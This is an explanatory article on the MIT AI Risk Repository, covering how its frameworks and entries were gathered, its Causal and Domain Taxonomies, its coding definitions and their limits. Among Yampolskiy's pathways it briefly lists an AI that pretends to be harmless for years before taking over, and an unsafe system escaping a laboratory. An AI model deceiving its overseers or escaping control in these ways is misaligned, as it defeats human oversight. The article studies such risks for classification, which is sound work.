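# The MIT AI Risk Repository's causal and domain taxonomies

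## What the repository is and how its entries were collected

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a free public database of risks from artificial intelligence (AI), with two schemes for classifying them. Its maintainers collect lists of AI risks that others have published, copy the items into a spreadsheet almost word for word, and label them. Each item is called an *entry*, and a document that proposes its own list or classification of AI risks is called a *framework*. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, counted 1,725 entries from 74 frameworks. Their paper appeared in the journal *Patterns* on 30 March 2026, after a preprint in August 2024.

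The Causal Taxonomy sorts entries by who or what causes the risk, whether it is intentional, and at what stage of an AI system's life it arises. The Domain Taxonomy sorts them by subject into seven domains, such as misinformation, and 24 subdomains. Peter Slattery, Alexander Saeri and eight co-authors devised both. Most of the ten worked at the University of Queensland or at MIT FutureTech, a group that studies the economics and technology of computing. The repository is now part of the wider MIT AI Risk Initiative, whose *About Us* page lists companion projects on incidents, laws and countermeasures.

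The team set out to fix inconsistent vocabulary in writing on AI risk, where a word can refer to several problems and a single problem can have several names. For example, "privacy" may refer in one list to a chatbot leaking personal data from its training material, and in another to citizens' freedom from surveillance. These problems have different remedies, and the repository classifies leaks under privacy and security but mass surveillance under malicious actors. In *The AI Risk Repository*, the preprint that launched the project, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) also found that some of their source documents used "harms of AI", "AI ethics", "ethical issues" and "social impacts" where others used "risks".

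They argue that without an agreed list of risks, a company may publish a safety plan that covers only a few, and an auditor cannot easily say what an audit should include. The argument is plausible, but it rests on examples, and they do not measure how much harm or wasted work the lack of a list has caused.

### Risk, harm, hazard and capability

For "risk" the team borrowed a definition from the Society for Risk Analysis, a scholarly association: "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence", here one associated with developing or deploying AI. This is about as loose as a definition of risk can be. It asks only that something bad could happen, and leaves open how likely it is, how bad it would be and for whom. A tighter wording would have shut out much of the material. Of the 43 frameworks in the first edition, only three defined risk at all, and they disagreed. One called it the impact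 of uncertainty on objectives, another the consequence of an event combined with its likelihood. The third, by Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, gave a notional equation:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

They define a hazard as a source of danger with the potential to harm. Exposure is the extent to which people or things come into contact with the hazard, and vulnerability is how badly that contact affects them. Risk is the product of the three, so even a severe hazard carries no risk if no people or things are exposed to it.

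Readers need three more definitions to understand the repository's categories. A *harm* is an injury or loss to a person, a group, a society or something else of value. A *hazard* is a source or circumstance that could lead to harm. A *capability* is something an AI system can do, even if it never does.

ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guidance for people who write safety standards, also defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. Its definition of harm is narrower, covering injury or damage to health, and damage to property or the environment. Many of the concerns in writing about AI, such as biased hiring or the decay of shared public facts, fit this definition poorly or not at all. The definitions of risk differ even more. The Guide defines risk as a combination of the probability that harm occurs and its severity, and repository entries include neither. By the Guide's definitions,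 most of the 1,725 "risks" are therefore hazards or harms that still need to be assessed. The Guide's basic vocabulary has no separate term for capability. A capability can be part of a hazard, but the same skill in biology that helps one person build a weapon can help another design a vaccine.

One case shows how the three framings differ. Suppose a person with some laboratory training wants to make a virus spread more easily, and an AI model can guide them through the difficult steps.

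- Described by the harm, the risk is the illness and death in the outbreak that follows.
- Described by the hazard, it is the situation beforehand, in which a person with that aim can reach a model with that knowledge. No one has yet fallen ill, and perhaps no one will.
- Described by the capability, it is the bare fact that the model can give working guidance. That remains true if every user is a saint.

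All three describe one danger. In Hendrycks and Mazeika's equation the capability helps to make up the hazard, while the number of people who might meet the virus, and their lack of immunity, supply the other two terms. In the repository the same danger has at least two possible homes. Subdomain 4.2, on cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, covers using AI to develop weapons and also using weapons to cause mass harm, so its description runs hazard and harm together. Subdomain 7.2, on AI possessing dangerous capabilities, covers systems whose abilities raise their potential for mass harm, weapons development among them. Two frameworks could discuss the same virus and end up in different domains because one wrote about terrorists and the other about models. (The numbers are the paper's. The repository's own web page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*,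 swaps 4.2 with the subdomain on fraud, so that weapons become 4.3.)

### Four editions

The team calls the database "living", meaning that it keeps adding frameworks. There have been four editions.

| Edition | Frameworks | Entries | Subdomains |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 43 | 777 | 23 |
| December 2024 | 56 | over 1,000 | 23 |
| April 2025 | 65 | over 1,600 | 24 |
| December 2025 | 74 | 1,725 | 24 |

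The extra subdomain covers multi-agent risks, which arise when several AI systems interact. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) gives a rounded number of new entries for each edition. These add up to roughly 1,870, so the exact total in the *Patterns* paper is more reliable. No fifth edition seems to have followed. In August 2026, the Initiative's index of its publications for AI assistants still listed December 2025 as the latest version update. Readers may find two sets of totals on the website because the About Us page still gives the April 2025 figures.

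The entry count has grown faster than the number of frameworks, but this is weak evidence about whether AI has become more dangerous. An entry is a category or subcategory in a framework. If a framework has a heading for privacy risks and a subheading for leaks of sensitive information, both can become entries. The database also includes three related taxonomies by Laura Weidinger and her colleagues, from 2021, 2022 and 2023, so a danger that appears in all three is counted three times. The total of 1,725 entries measures how much classifying people have done, and nobody has worked out how many distinct dangers those entries describe.

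### Finding the frameworks

Slattery and colleagues compiled the first edition through a rapid systematic review, a literature search that follows written rules but takes some shortcuts to save time. They publicly registered their plan in April 2024. On 4 April they searched Scopus, a large index of academic work, and seven preprint servers for English-language documents that contained a term for AI, one of "framework", "review" or a form of "taxonomy", and one of "risk", "harm" or "hazard".

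To qualify, a document had to propose a new classification of AI risks that covered several sectors and places. This ruled out frameworks limited to a single industry, country, product or kind of risk, such as unfair decisions. The criteria also excluded papers that only repeated someone else's classification, as well as book chapters, theses and editorials.

Two other exclusions bear on the distinction between harm and hazard. The team left out documents that discussed the impacts or consequences of AI without specifying risks, which probably removed some writing about harms. It also left out documents that treated the sources of risk only at a high level of abstraction, which probably removed some writing about hazards. Both rules are reasonable for a project meant to produce usable lists, but the remaining literature leans toward authors who put causes and consequences under the same heading.

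The searches and later consultations produced 17,288 different records, far too many for two people to read. They used ASReview, a program that learns from its users' decisions. A person marks some titles and abstracts as relevant or irrelevant, the program estimates which of the rest look promising, and those move to the front of the queue. The screeners stop when relevant papers dry up. Their rule had four conditions:

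1. every one of four papers already known to be important has appeared;
2. the screeners have read at least twice the estimated number of relevant records;
3. they have read more than a tenth of the collection;
4. the last 50 records contained nothing relevant.

They met all but the first. One of the four known papers sat several thousand places down the queue, which they attributed to a bug in the model. They switched to a small neural network, which placed the missing paper within the first two records. This is reassuring about the second model, but it is a little worrying that the first could also have buried a relevant paper that nobody already knew about. In the end, people screened 7,945 records and left 9,343 unread based on the program's ranking.

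The team then read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Only 21 came from the database search. The researchers found another 13 by following citations backwards and forwards from papers they already had, and experts, some of whom had written documents already chosen, suggested nine more. Without those two extra steps, the first edition would have had fewer than half its sources, which suggests that many people who classify AI risks do not describe their work using the search terms.

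The 31 frameworks added since then came from suggestions. Under the procedure in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024), experts and members of the public can propose a document through a form or by email, and at least one reviewer checks it against the original criteria. The spreadsheet publicly lists which documents were included and excluded. This is a sensible way to stay current, but unlike a systematic search, it can miss relevant documents simply because nobody suggested them. The 2026 database therefore combines 43 frameworks from a structured review with 31 from recommendations.

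### Copying out the entries

Five of the authors extracted the original entries. For each risk, they recorded details of the source, the page number, and the name and description of the category and of any subcategory. They worked individually after practising on shared samples, and met regularly to settle doubtful cases.

The team's main rule was to keep each author's own wording and divisions. They took this rule from grounded theory, a tradition in social research in which analysts develop concepts from the material and try not to impose them beforehand. Anyone who doubts an entry can check it against the page it came from, but a passage that was vague in the source remains vague in the database.

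The coders classified 668 of the 777 original entries (86%) by cause. Another 65 gave too little information to classify, and 43 did not meet the team's definition of risk, though the published total still includes them. These figures leave one entry unaccounted for. The coders were able to classify somewhat more of the entries, 91%, under the Domain Taxonomy.

### Best-fit framework synthesis

After collecting the entries, the team needed categories to sort them into. Researchers can fit the material into an existing scheme, which is quick but misses whatever the scheme overlooks. They can also read all the material and derive categories from it, which is more open-minded but slow and hard for others to repeat.

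Best-fit framework synthesis is a compromise between the two. It comes from health research, where Carroll, Booth and Cooper demonstrated it in 2011 on a review of people's views about taking preventive drugs. It proceeds as follows:

1. Collect the published frameworks on the subject.
2. Choose the one that suits the purpose best.
3. Sort the material into its categories, using its definitions.
4. Gather whatever will not fit and look for common themes in it.
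5. Change the framework to make room, by rewording a category, adding one or rearranging the structure.
6. Sort again, and repeat until the framework stops changing.

The team followed this process twice, starting from Roman Yampolskiy's taxonomy for causes and from Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy for domains. Weidinger's taxonomy covered language models, and the entries that most often failed to fit it concerned system failures, security weaknesses, and races between developers or failures of governance. In the fourth step, the team added new categories for these entries.

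Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the method has a weakness, which is that the starting framework can still influence the categories after every revision. Analysts change a category only when an entry plainly fails to fit. If an entry fits tolerably well, nothing prompts them to ask whether a different starting point would have divided the field differently. Someone who began with a taxonomy of capabilities, for example, might have ended up with a domain for each major ability and a leftover domain for social effects. To guard against this problem, the team coded the exact wording of the sources. This protects individual entries from reinterpretation but does not make the categories neutral.

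### Why there are two taxonomies

The authors first aimed for a single classification scheme, but this failed because the frameworks covered different aspects of risk. Some, which they call high-level, described how, when or why a risk arises, with categories such as "Diffusion of responsibility" or "Humans create dangerous AI by mistake". Others, which they call mid-level, listed particular hazards and harms, with categories such as "Misuse" or "Noisy Training Data", and included little about causes.

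Causal and domain categories don't nest inside each other. Noisy training data might be a person's mistake, but so might dozens of unrelated things, and misuse can follow from many different failures of responsibility. A single hierarchy would have had to repeat one set of categories under every category in the other. The team therefore made two intersecting taxonomies and classified each entry in both, as far as its text allowed. A user can select the entries on discrimination and then separate intentional unfairness from accidental unfairness.

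The two taxonomies also let a coder place a risk in one of 648 categories by making four fairly simple choices. The Causal Taxonomy has three variables with three values each, which makes 27 combinations, and each combination can be paired with any of 24 subdomains.

The split separates causes from everything else. It does not separate hazards from harms, because the Domain Taxonomy inherited a mixture of the two from the mid-level frameworks, and the reasoning behind it does not involve capability. Descriptions of the Domain Taxonomy are inconsistent on hazards and harms. In 2024 its subdomains were called a classification of "hazards and harms", whereas the abstract of the *Patterns* paper describes the taxonomy as sorting risks "by their effects". Several subdomains are hard to read as effects. For example, governance failure is a condition that makes bad outcomes more likely, and possessing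 a dangerous capability is a property of a system.

### How coders assign an entry

*Coding* means assigning an entry to categories by comparing its text with written definitions. Three of the authors coded the first edition. One person coded each entry, and the team discussed unclear cases. Since the second edition, a single author has extracted and coded the new material, and still refers difficult cases to the group.

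In the Causal Taxonomy, coders mark a risk's timing as "Other" if the source presents it as arising both before and after deployment, and they do the same for mixed causes and mixed intentions. The Domain Taxonomy has no equivalent category, so coders put an entry that touches several subdomains in the one that seems most relevant. "The AI Risk Repository" acknowledges that the domains overlap and gives the example of disinformation written by AI, which fits equally well under misinformation and malicious actors.

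Coders are also supposed to classify each risk as the source presents it, even if its author meant something else. If an author thinks developers are ultimately responsible for biased outputs but writes "the model generates…", the coder records AI as the cause. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that this happens. The Causal Taxonomy therefore records how people write about AI risk, and any conclusion about what causes that risk needs other evidence.

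### Limits of the method, and outside checks

The most serious gap is the lack of evidence on whether a second person using the same definitions would assign the same labels. The team reports no test in which outside coders labelled a sample of entries, and no independent group appears to have published one. The team did compare its members' judgements when choosing documents. Two screeners agreed on 21 of 23 trial records, and a double check of a tenth of the full texts produced complete agreement. Those figures don't measure agreement on coding, which is much harder than deciding whether a paper contains a taxonomy.

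Such a test is not difficult to run. Two people label the same entries separately, and the analyst corrects their agreement for luck, usually with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the proportion of entries on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the proportion on which they would agree if they guessed at random with the same overall mix of labels. The correction matters in this database because some labels are so common. In the 2026 edition, 62% of the coded entries are post-deployment, 13% are pre-deployment and 25% are "Other". Two people guessing in those proportions would agree about 46% of the time (0.62² + 0.13² + 0.25²), so 80% agreement on timing would yield a kappa of only about 0.63. Without a kappa, a difference of two or three percentage points between categories may reflect one coder's habits, though a large difference is less likely to.

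The choice of documents also limits the repository. All of them are in English, although authors in China account for eight of the first 43 frameworks, second only to the United States with 12. The team excluded frameworks that cover a single kind of risk, so the detailed literatures on medical AI and algorithmic unfairness are included only as far as more general frameworks summarised them. This was one of two rules the team added after registering its plan. Registration is meant to discourage changes made in light of the results, but the team disclosed both additions and said it wanted to keep only the most relevant documents.

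The frameworks are uneven in quality. Most did not describe their methods in any detail, and in the first edition the most common method was a narrative review, in which authors summarise the literature they happen to know. A synthesis of such work can inherit its mistakes. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), the initiative's own paper on a sister taxonomy of countermeasures, warns that building categories from themes in the literature could reproduce the literature's conceptual confusions. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026), by outside researchers, criticises that taxonomy for relying on published documents rather than real incidents. Both criticisms also apply to the risk repository, but the second applies less strongly because the December 2025 edition added one framework derived from 499 publicly reported incidents and another derived from 135.

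The database also does not record how likely or severe any risk is, or how one risk might set off another. A category's frequency shows how often it appears in the source taxonomies, which is a poor guide to its importance. The welfare of AI systems appeared in only one document in the first edition. Slattery and colleagues also concede that the database does not distinguish "instrumental" risks, such as a badly trained model, from "terminal" ones, in which someone comes to harm. In the terms set out earlier, it lists hazards and harms together without labelling which is which.

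Outside critics have so far questioned the repository's usefulness more than its accuracy. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), which presents a rival scheme for auditing AI systems, calls the repository "a map of the territory, not a tool for traversing it", because it does not show how to measure any given risk. The scheme's developers have their own product to recommend, but the observation is fair, and the repository's authors had already said that they offer no criteria for deciding when a system poses a risk.

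Other researchers have found the domain taxonomy usable. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) sorts the risks that OpenAI singles out for testing in its policy on severe dangers into the taxonomy's 24 subdomains. This shows that people outside the project can apply the definitions, but the paper did not test whether they apply them as the original coders would.

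*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) comes closer to a test of coverage. Its research team built a taxonomy of AI harms from Reddit discussions, then marked by hand how far the taxonomy covered each MIT subdomain. They marked overreliance on AI and pollution of the information ecosystem as covered, competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities as partly covered, and AI welfare as not covered. The four categories they matched to dangerous capabilities concern security weaknesses, malware, misleading content and political propaganda, which are things that people do with AI or suffer from it. They also matched the first two to the MIT subdomain on security vulnerabilities and attacks.

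## Classifying risks by entity, intent and timing

The Causal Taxonomy began as a table of eight ways an AI system could become dangerous. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, drew it up because he thought popular culture had focused on one rather unlikely story, in which a machine becomes self-aware and rebels. His *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) sorted systems by the stage at which they become dangerous and by the reason. The paper appeared online in November 2015 and in workshop proceedings in 2016, the date the repository uses.

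Three of his four reasons why a system may become dangerous lie outside the system. People may make it dangerous on purpose or by mistake, or something in its surroundings may interfere with it. The fourth is that the system changes itself. The examples in this table are his.

| Reason | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | (a) A saboteur with access to the code makes it unsafe | (b) A hacker reverses a sign, so a system meant to cure cancer tries to cause it |
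| By mistake | (c) Designers give the system goals that don't match human values | (d) The system misinterprets a spoken command |
| Environment | (e) A complete AI arrives in a signal from space | (f) A cosmic ray flips the one bit that kept the system friendly |
| Independently | (g) A system that improves itself develops goals of its own | (h) A system pretends to be harmless for years, then takes over |

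*Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) pointed out that Yampolskiy's table is meant to cover every route to a dangerous system, however unlikely the route or mild the damage. A message from aliens therefore takes up as much of the table as bad design. Yampolskiy argued that deliberately malicious design matters most, because a designer who wants a dangerous system can also build in all the other faults.

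Yampolskiy's table classifies hazards by how a system becomes a potential source of harm. It does not cover who gets hurt or how badly.

Slattery and colleagues chose it as their starting framework because it was simple and comprehensive, its categories were adequately defined, and only four of the documents they had found had more citations. An earlier adaptation, *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020), had reduced the table to "on purpose" and "by mistake" because it dealt only with kinds of risk that existing systems had already produced. The repository team instead kept the AI system as a possible cause and eventually allowed it to have intentions.

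### From cause to entity

Yampolskiy's four columns combine two questions, namely who or what made the system dangerous and whether anyone meant it. "On purpose" covers both at once, since it implies a person outside the system who wanted the result. Before coding anything, the team split the columns into two variables, cause and intent, and kept timing as a third. The first version looked like this:

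- Cause could be internal to the AI system, external to it, both, or unclear.
- Intent could be intentional, unintentional, both, environmental, or unclear.
- Timing could be before deployment, after deployment, both, or unclear.

The team then translated each of the eight pathways into the new variables. Both "independently" pathways became internal and unintentional. This is odd for pathway (h), because a system that fakes good behaviour until it can seize control is acting deliberately. The written guidance allowed for intent on the AI's part, but none of the eight translations used that option.

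Three authors tried this version on a set of entries and had trouble deciding what "cause" covered, because a person's intention and the stage of development also seemed to be part of the cause. They found that in most cases they had simply labeled the main actor, such as a human or an AI, so they replaced "cause" with "actor".

They also moved "environmental" from the intent variable to the actor variable, because it described the absence of an actor. Coders had used it as a level of intent only where there was no actor, and all of those cases could equally well count as unintentional. "Unclear" became "ambiguous", because coders could confuse "unclear" with "unintentional". They also noticed that a source that is ambiguous about the cause of a risk differs from one that clearly blames something other than people or AI, such as aliens, which one document mentioned.

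By the end of three rounds, "actor" had become "entity", and all three variables had "Other" as their third level. "Entity" is more neutral, although its definition still refers to a decision or action.

The revisions made the scheme much easier to use by cutting the number of possible combinations from 80 (4 × 5 × 4) to 27. They also made room for cases where an AI system causes harm on purpose, which had no clear place in Yampolskiy's columns. But because of the merger, coders can no longer distinguish a source that described two causes from one that described none, since both go under "Other".

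### What each level means

The clear examples in this table, except the cosmic ray, come from Slattery and colleagues. Most of the borderline examples are hypothetical cases on which two coders could reasonably disagree.

| Level | Definition | Clear example | Borderline example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity: human | A human decision or action causes the risk | A developer chooses poor training data | A patient follows a chatbot's bad medical advice |
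| Entity: AI | A decision or action by an AI system causes the risk | A system generates harmful content | A system repeats a prejudice from data that people chose |
| Entity: other | Something else causes the risk, human and AI action combine, or the source is ambiguous | A cosmic ray corrupts a system | Complex development software "could bring threats", with no mention of who would exploit it |
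| Intent: intentional | The risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal | A programmer makes a system deceive people | A company knows that its data centre will strain the local water supply, but does not want this |
| Intent: unintentional | The risk is an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal | A system becomes biased because its training data were incomplete | A company releases a system after a warning that it might fail |
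| Intent: other | The source does not make the intention clear, or describes both kinds | Outside tools connected to a chatbot raise privacy issues | A system may violate privacy through the data it collects |
| Timing: pre-deployment | The risk occurs before deployment | A coding error leaves a weakness in a model | A model still under test damages an outsider's computer |
| Timing: post-deployment | The risk occurs after training and deployment | Someone misuses a released system | Attackers exploit a weakness that dates from development |
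| Timing: other | The source gives no clear time, or describes both stages | Training and running a model both consume energy | A system lacks "resilience against adversarial attacks" |

Coders follow the source's presentation of a risk, so their choice of entity can depend on how the source words it. Slattery and colleagues, for example, give "choosing poor training data" as a human cause, but they illustrate intent with an AI system that inadvertently develops biases from incomplete training data. Both examples could easily describe the same event.

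Intent is harder to classify. In ordinary speech, a person intends what they are trying to bring about, and perhaps the steps they take to get there. Philosophers and lawyers often distinguish this from what a person merely foresees. The repository's definition removes the distinction because it treats any expected outcome of pursuing a goal as intentional, including a foreseen side effect. The company whose data centre uses a lot of water would therefore count as causing a water shortage intentionally.

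The coders do not seem to have applied the definition so literally. They labelled 67% of the entries on environmental harm as unintentional and only 10% as intentional. Some sources may present the damage as unexpected, but most people who build a data centre expect its electricity consumption. The coders more likely took "expected" to mean something close to "wanted". That reading is sensible, but it differs from the written definition, and a new coder who followed the text could get quite different results.

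A coder who labels a risk "intentional" when the entity is an AI system is claiming that the source presents the system as pursuing a goal and that the harm is an expected outcome of pursuing it. The system need not be conscious or malicious. A chess program pursues a win in this sense, and taking its opponent's queen is an expected outcome even though the program has no feelings about the opponent.

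The definition doesn't specify who must expect the outcome. Consider a video service whose recommendation system maximises viewing time and ends up showing people increasingly angry videos. Longer viewing is the expected outcome. Viewers' anger could be a means to that outcome, which would make it intentional, or a by-product that the system's calculations don't include. The engineers may have expected the anger when the system could not, or the reverse. For a chatbot, people also dispute whether it has goals at all. Coders avoid this dispute by following the source, so "AI, intentional" means only that the source describes a system as acting toward the harmful result. The definition fits least well when an entry describes only what a system is able to do, because the system is not yet pursuing a goal that could have an expected outcome.

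Timing depends on what deployment means, which Yampolskiy never defined. Slattery and colleagues took it to mean that end users, rather than only developers, are using a product. By this definition, a model that a company is still testing is pre-deployment even if it harms someone outside the company. Yampolskiy classed one similar case as post-deployment, in which hackers or campaigners for machine rights help an unsafe system escape from a laboratory after its makers had planned never to release it. That system never has an end user, so it would be hard to call post-deployment in the repository.

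Yampolskiy's rows record when a system *acquires* its dangerous properties, whereas the repository records when the risk *occurs*. If a programmer makes an error in March and thieves use it to steal medical records in October, Yampolskiy's timing is March. The repository's timing depends on what the source calls the risk. If the source writes about the vulnerable code, it is describing a hazard and the entry is pre-deployment, but if it writes about the stolen records, it is describing a harm and the entry is post-deployment.

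Timing partly reflects whether an author thinks in terms of hazards or harms, a distinction for which the Causal Taxonomy has no variable. Yampolskiy also applied his own rule inconsistently, listing bugs in the source code among mistakes made before deployment and undetected bugs among mistakes made after it.

### How the entries are distributed

| Variable | Level | August 2024 | 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
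| Entity | Human | 34% | 38% |
| | AI | 51% | 42% |
| | Other | 15% | 20% |
| Intent | Intentional | 35% | 35% |
| | Unintentional | 37% | 35% |
| | Other | 27% | 30% |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | 10% | 13% |
| | Post-deployment | 65% | 62% |
| | Other | 24% | 25% |

These percentages are shares of the entries that coders could classify by cause. The figures vary slightly within the 2026 paper, which in places gives 37% for human and 21% for other.

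The most common of the 27 combinations in 2026 is a human intentionally causing a risk after deployment (misuse), with 18% of entries. An AI system unintentionally causing a risk after deployment (malfunction) is second, with 14%. If entity, intent and timing were unrelated, the overall shares would imply only about 8% for the first combination (0.38 × 0.35 × 0.62) and about 9% for the second. The literature therefore tends to associate humans with misuse and AI with malfunction. Around three-fifths of the entries with a human cause are intentional, compared with around a fifth of those with an AI cause.

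Some well-known risks make up a small share of the repository's entries. Risks that an AI system causes intentionally account for roughly 8% to 10% of entries across all three timings. Yampolskiy's greatest worry, a person who deliberately builds a dangerous system, falls mostly under human, intentional and pre-deployment, a combination that accounts for 2% of entries. These percentages don't measure how important each risk is.

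The largest change between the two editions is in entity. In 2024 just over half the entries listed AI as the cause, and by 2026 the share had fallen by nine percentage points. The two most common combinations of entity, intent and timing also swapped places, after unintentional AI risks following deployment had led by 18% to 17% in 2024. The 2026 supplement still describes a majority of risks as due to AI, but gives the figure as 42%.

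The frameworks added after the first edition have a different emphasis, which is a more plausible explanation for the change in the totals than humans becoming more responsible for AI risk in under two years. If the older entries kept their labels, and coders could classify the same proportion of old and new entries, then they must have attributed about 41% of the added entries to humans and about 35% to AI to produce the 2026 totals. In the first edition, AI was the more common label. One addition, a taxonomy of generative AI misuse by Nahema Marchal and her colleagues, contributed only risks that the coders labelled as human and intentional. Adding a few more frameworks of that kind would change the totals again.

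Between 2024 and 2026, the results changed much less when counted by framework than by entry. In 2024, 40 of the 41 frameworks with codable risks had at least one risk that coders attributed to AI, and 34 had at least one that they attributed to humans. In 2026, the counts were 70 and 65 out of 74. Most frameworks include both kinds of risk, and the percentages of entries mostly reflect how many headings each author gave to each kind. A document with 60 narrow subcategories affects the totals far more than one with six broad ones.

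The sources may not explain all of the change, because the one person who codes the new material may have slightly different habits, which would shift some entries between human and AI. The predominance of post-deployment risks seems to describe the literature more reliably, since it barely changed when the database more than doubled. But it is little help in deciding when to intervene, because many authors date a risk by when the harm occurs, not by when the mistake that led to it was made.

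### Objections to a single cause

Many AI accidents have both human and AI causes. Suppose that a hospital's AI system recommends the wrong dose of a drug, a tired nurse gives it to the patient, and managers had recently abolished the second check that would have caught the mistake. The coder has to choose one entity, so the classification leaves out either the AI's recommendation or the part played by the nurse and managers.

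Slattery and colleagues accept this point as a limitation. They cite Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, whose book *Engineering a Safer World* treats accidents as failures of control across a system of people, software, organisations and rules. She argues that looking for the one part that failed usually leaves out most of the explanation. Slattery and colleagues respond that the taxonomy records the main cause as the source presents it, and that "Other" is available when no single entity fits. They also warn that any such scheme reveals some aspects of risk and obscures others.

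The defence works if readers use the taxonomy to search the literature, since someone looking for work on careless developers will find much of it under "human, unintentional". It is much weaker if they use the taxonomy to guide prevention, as a label such as "caused by AI" encourages them to do. In the hospital case, restoring the second check might prevent more deaths than improving the model, but a reader who filtered for AI-caused risks and looked for technical remedies might never consider the check.

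The scheme could have been less restrictive. Yampolskiy had already admitted that most of his examples fitted several categories, and that he had put each where he thought it was most likely to occur. The first draft of the Causal Taxonomy had a "both" level for cause. Restoring that level for entity, or letting coders select both human and AI, would preserve combined causes but make the table larger. This would not satisfy Leveson, who wants to understand how the parts interact as well as list them, but it would make the interactions possible to find.

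Timing has a comparable problem, because companies now release a model, retrain or adjust it, and release it again, often while millions of people continue to use the service. Slattery and colleagues also list these cycles among the taxonomy's limitations. If an update introduces a new bias, the fault arises before deployment of the new version but after deployment of the product. Their wording does not settle how to classify this case, because they explain deployment in terms of a *product* in use but define "post-deployment" in terms of a trained and deployed *model*.

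Yampolskiy noticed an early form of this problem, calling the line between pre-deployment and post-deployment "very blurry" for systems that improve themselves. He suggested dividing their history at the point where they reach human-level abilities or beyond, but that would not help with ordinary software updates. A simpler fix would be to date every risk relative to the version that produces it, so that the biased update counts as a pre-deployment fault. The problem probably has only a modest effect on the published percentages, because most entries describe risks in general terms and do not refer to a particular release. It would matter far more to someone applying the categories to real events.

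"Other" is the least satisfactory part of the taxonomy. Coders may use it when a source clearly describes humans and AI acting together, when the cause is neither of them, or when the source is too vague to tell. The shared label keeps the categories mutually exclusive and spares coders from guessing, which were reasonable aims, but the resulting percentage is nearly impossible to interpret because it mixes informative findings about risks with missing information. It also omits some of the missing information, because coders left some vague entries unclassified.

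About half of the classified entries in 2026 have "Other" for at least one of entity, intent and timing. The share with "Other" for all three doubled from 4% in 2024 to 8% in 2026, and the Causal Taxonomy gives almost no information about these entries.

The definition has also changed. In 2024, "Other" for entity meant that the risk had some other cause or was ambiguous. The 2026 paper explicitly adds interaction between humans and AI. This partly answers Leveson's objection, since the taxonomy now has a category that covers combined causes, but the same category also includes unrelated causes, such as cosmic rays, and ambiguous descriptions. In June 2026, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's website still gave the older wording for entity, and its wording for timing also differed from the paper's. The rise in "Other" from 15% to 20% could therefore reflect more writing about interaction, vaguer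 sources or a broader definition. Counting the entries that describe humans and AI causing a risk together would require reading the "Other" entries one by one.

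## Classifying risks by domain

The Domain Taxonomy groups risks by subject. It puts hiring software that marks down women under discrimination and a chatbot that gets a drug dose wrong under misinformation, though both can have the same three causal labels: AI, unintentional and post-deployment. Its categories began as a list of risks from language models.

### The starting taxonomy and its gaps

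Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022), in *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, drew up the list at the AI company DeepMind. They held workshops to think of risks, then looked for ones they had missed in research papers, policy documents and news reports. They ended up with 21 risks in six areas:

1. Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion, such as a model that associates Muslims with terrorism.
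2. Information hazards, such as a model that leaks private data.
3. Misinformation harms, such as bad medical advice.
4. Malicious uses, such as cheaper disinformation or more convincing scams.
5. Human-computer interaction harms, such as misplaced trust in a chatbot that seems human.
6. Environmental and socioeconomic harms, such as energy use or worse jobs.

These headings already mix hazards, harms and uses.

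Weidinger and colleagues also labelled each risk "observed" if there was evidence of it in language models, or "anticipated" if they only thought it likely enough to deserve attention. The copy of the taxonomy in the repository's supplement lists 20 risks, not 21, with ten under each label. For example, they labelled leaks of private information "observed" and help with code for cyberattacks "anticipated". The Domain Taxonomy has no such labels, so a subdomain can include both well-documented risks and risks that nobody has yet seen.

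Slattery and colleagues chose this taxonomy because it was among the most comprehensive and had been revised over several papers, which were among the most cited in the review. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger et al., 2021) had already set out six similar areas. By November 2025 that version had 1,106 citations, more than any other framework in the database. Popularity is a reasonable guide to which category names readers will recognise, but it is weaker evidence that the categories are good, because later authors who borrowed them will tend to produce entries that fit.

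Many of the gaps were deliberate. Weidinger and colleagues covered the risks of using language models but not those of training them, such as poor working conditions for the people who label data. They also left out models that handle images or control robots. They referred readers to other work on the safety of artificial general intelligence, a term for future systems that could match people at most intellectual tasks. The repository's sources cover all of these subjects, so many entries didn't fit any of Weidinger and colleagues' categories.

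The team filled the gaps in three rounds. In the first, one author tried to code 100 entries. The team then created a seventh domain for the entries on system safety and failures that had not fit, and added the other common unclassified risks to existing domains. It added security to privacy in domain 2, and competition between developers and governance failure to the socioeconomic harms in domain 6. It also added damage to shared public information and people's habit of handing important decisions to machines. The team merged some categories, such as leaking private information and inferring it, which had been separate risks.

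After another 100 entries, the team reworded the labels to fit systems that do more than write text. The same author then coded the remaining 577 entries, and the team wrote short definitions and split one subdomain in domain 7.

These revisions greatly changed the coverage, but they extended Weidinger's 2022 taxonomy more than they rethought it. The six original areas remain in the same order, with similar names. Coders placed the 2022 taxonomy's entries in 13 of the final 24 subdomains, and the other 11 now hold about 42% of all classified entries, mostly in domain 7.

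### The seven domains

Coders could place 1,506 of the 1,725 entries (87%) in a domain, and the shares of entries in this table are percentages of those 1,506. The share of documents is the proportion of frameworks with at least one entry in the category.

| Domain | Subdomain | Share of documents | Share of entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Discrimination and toxicity | All | 70% | 14% |
| | 1.1 Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 6% |
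| | 1.2 Exposure to toxic content | 33% | 8% |
| | 1.3 Unequal performance across groups | 16% | 1% |
| 2 Privacy and security | All | 67% | 13% |
| | 2.1 Compromise of privacy | 56% | 5% |
| | 2.2 AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | 34% | 7% |
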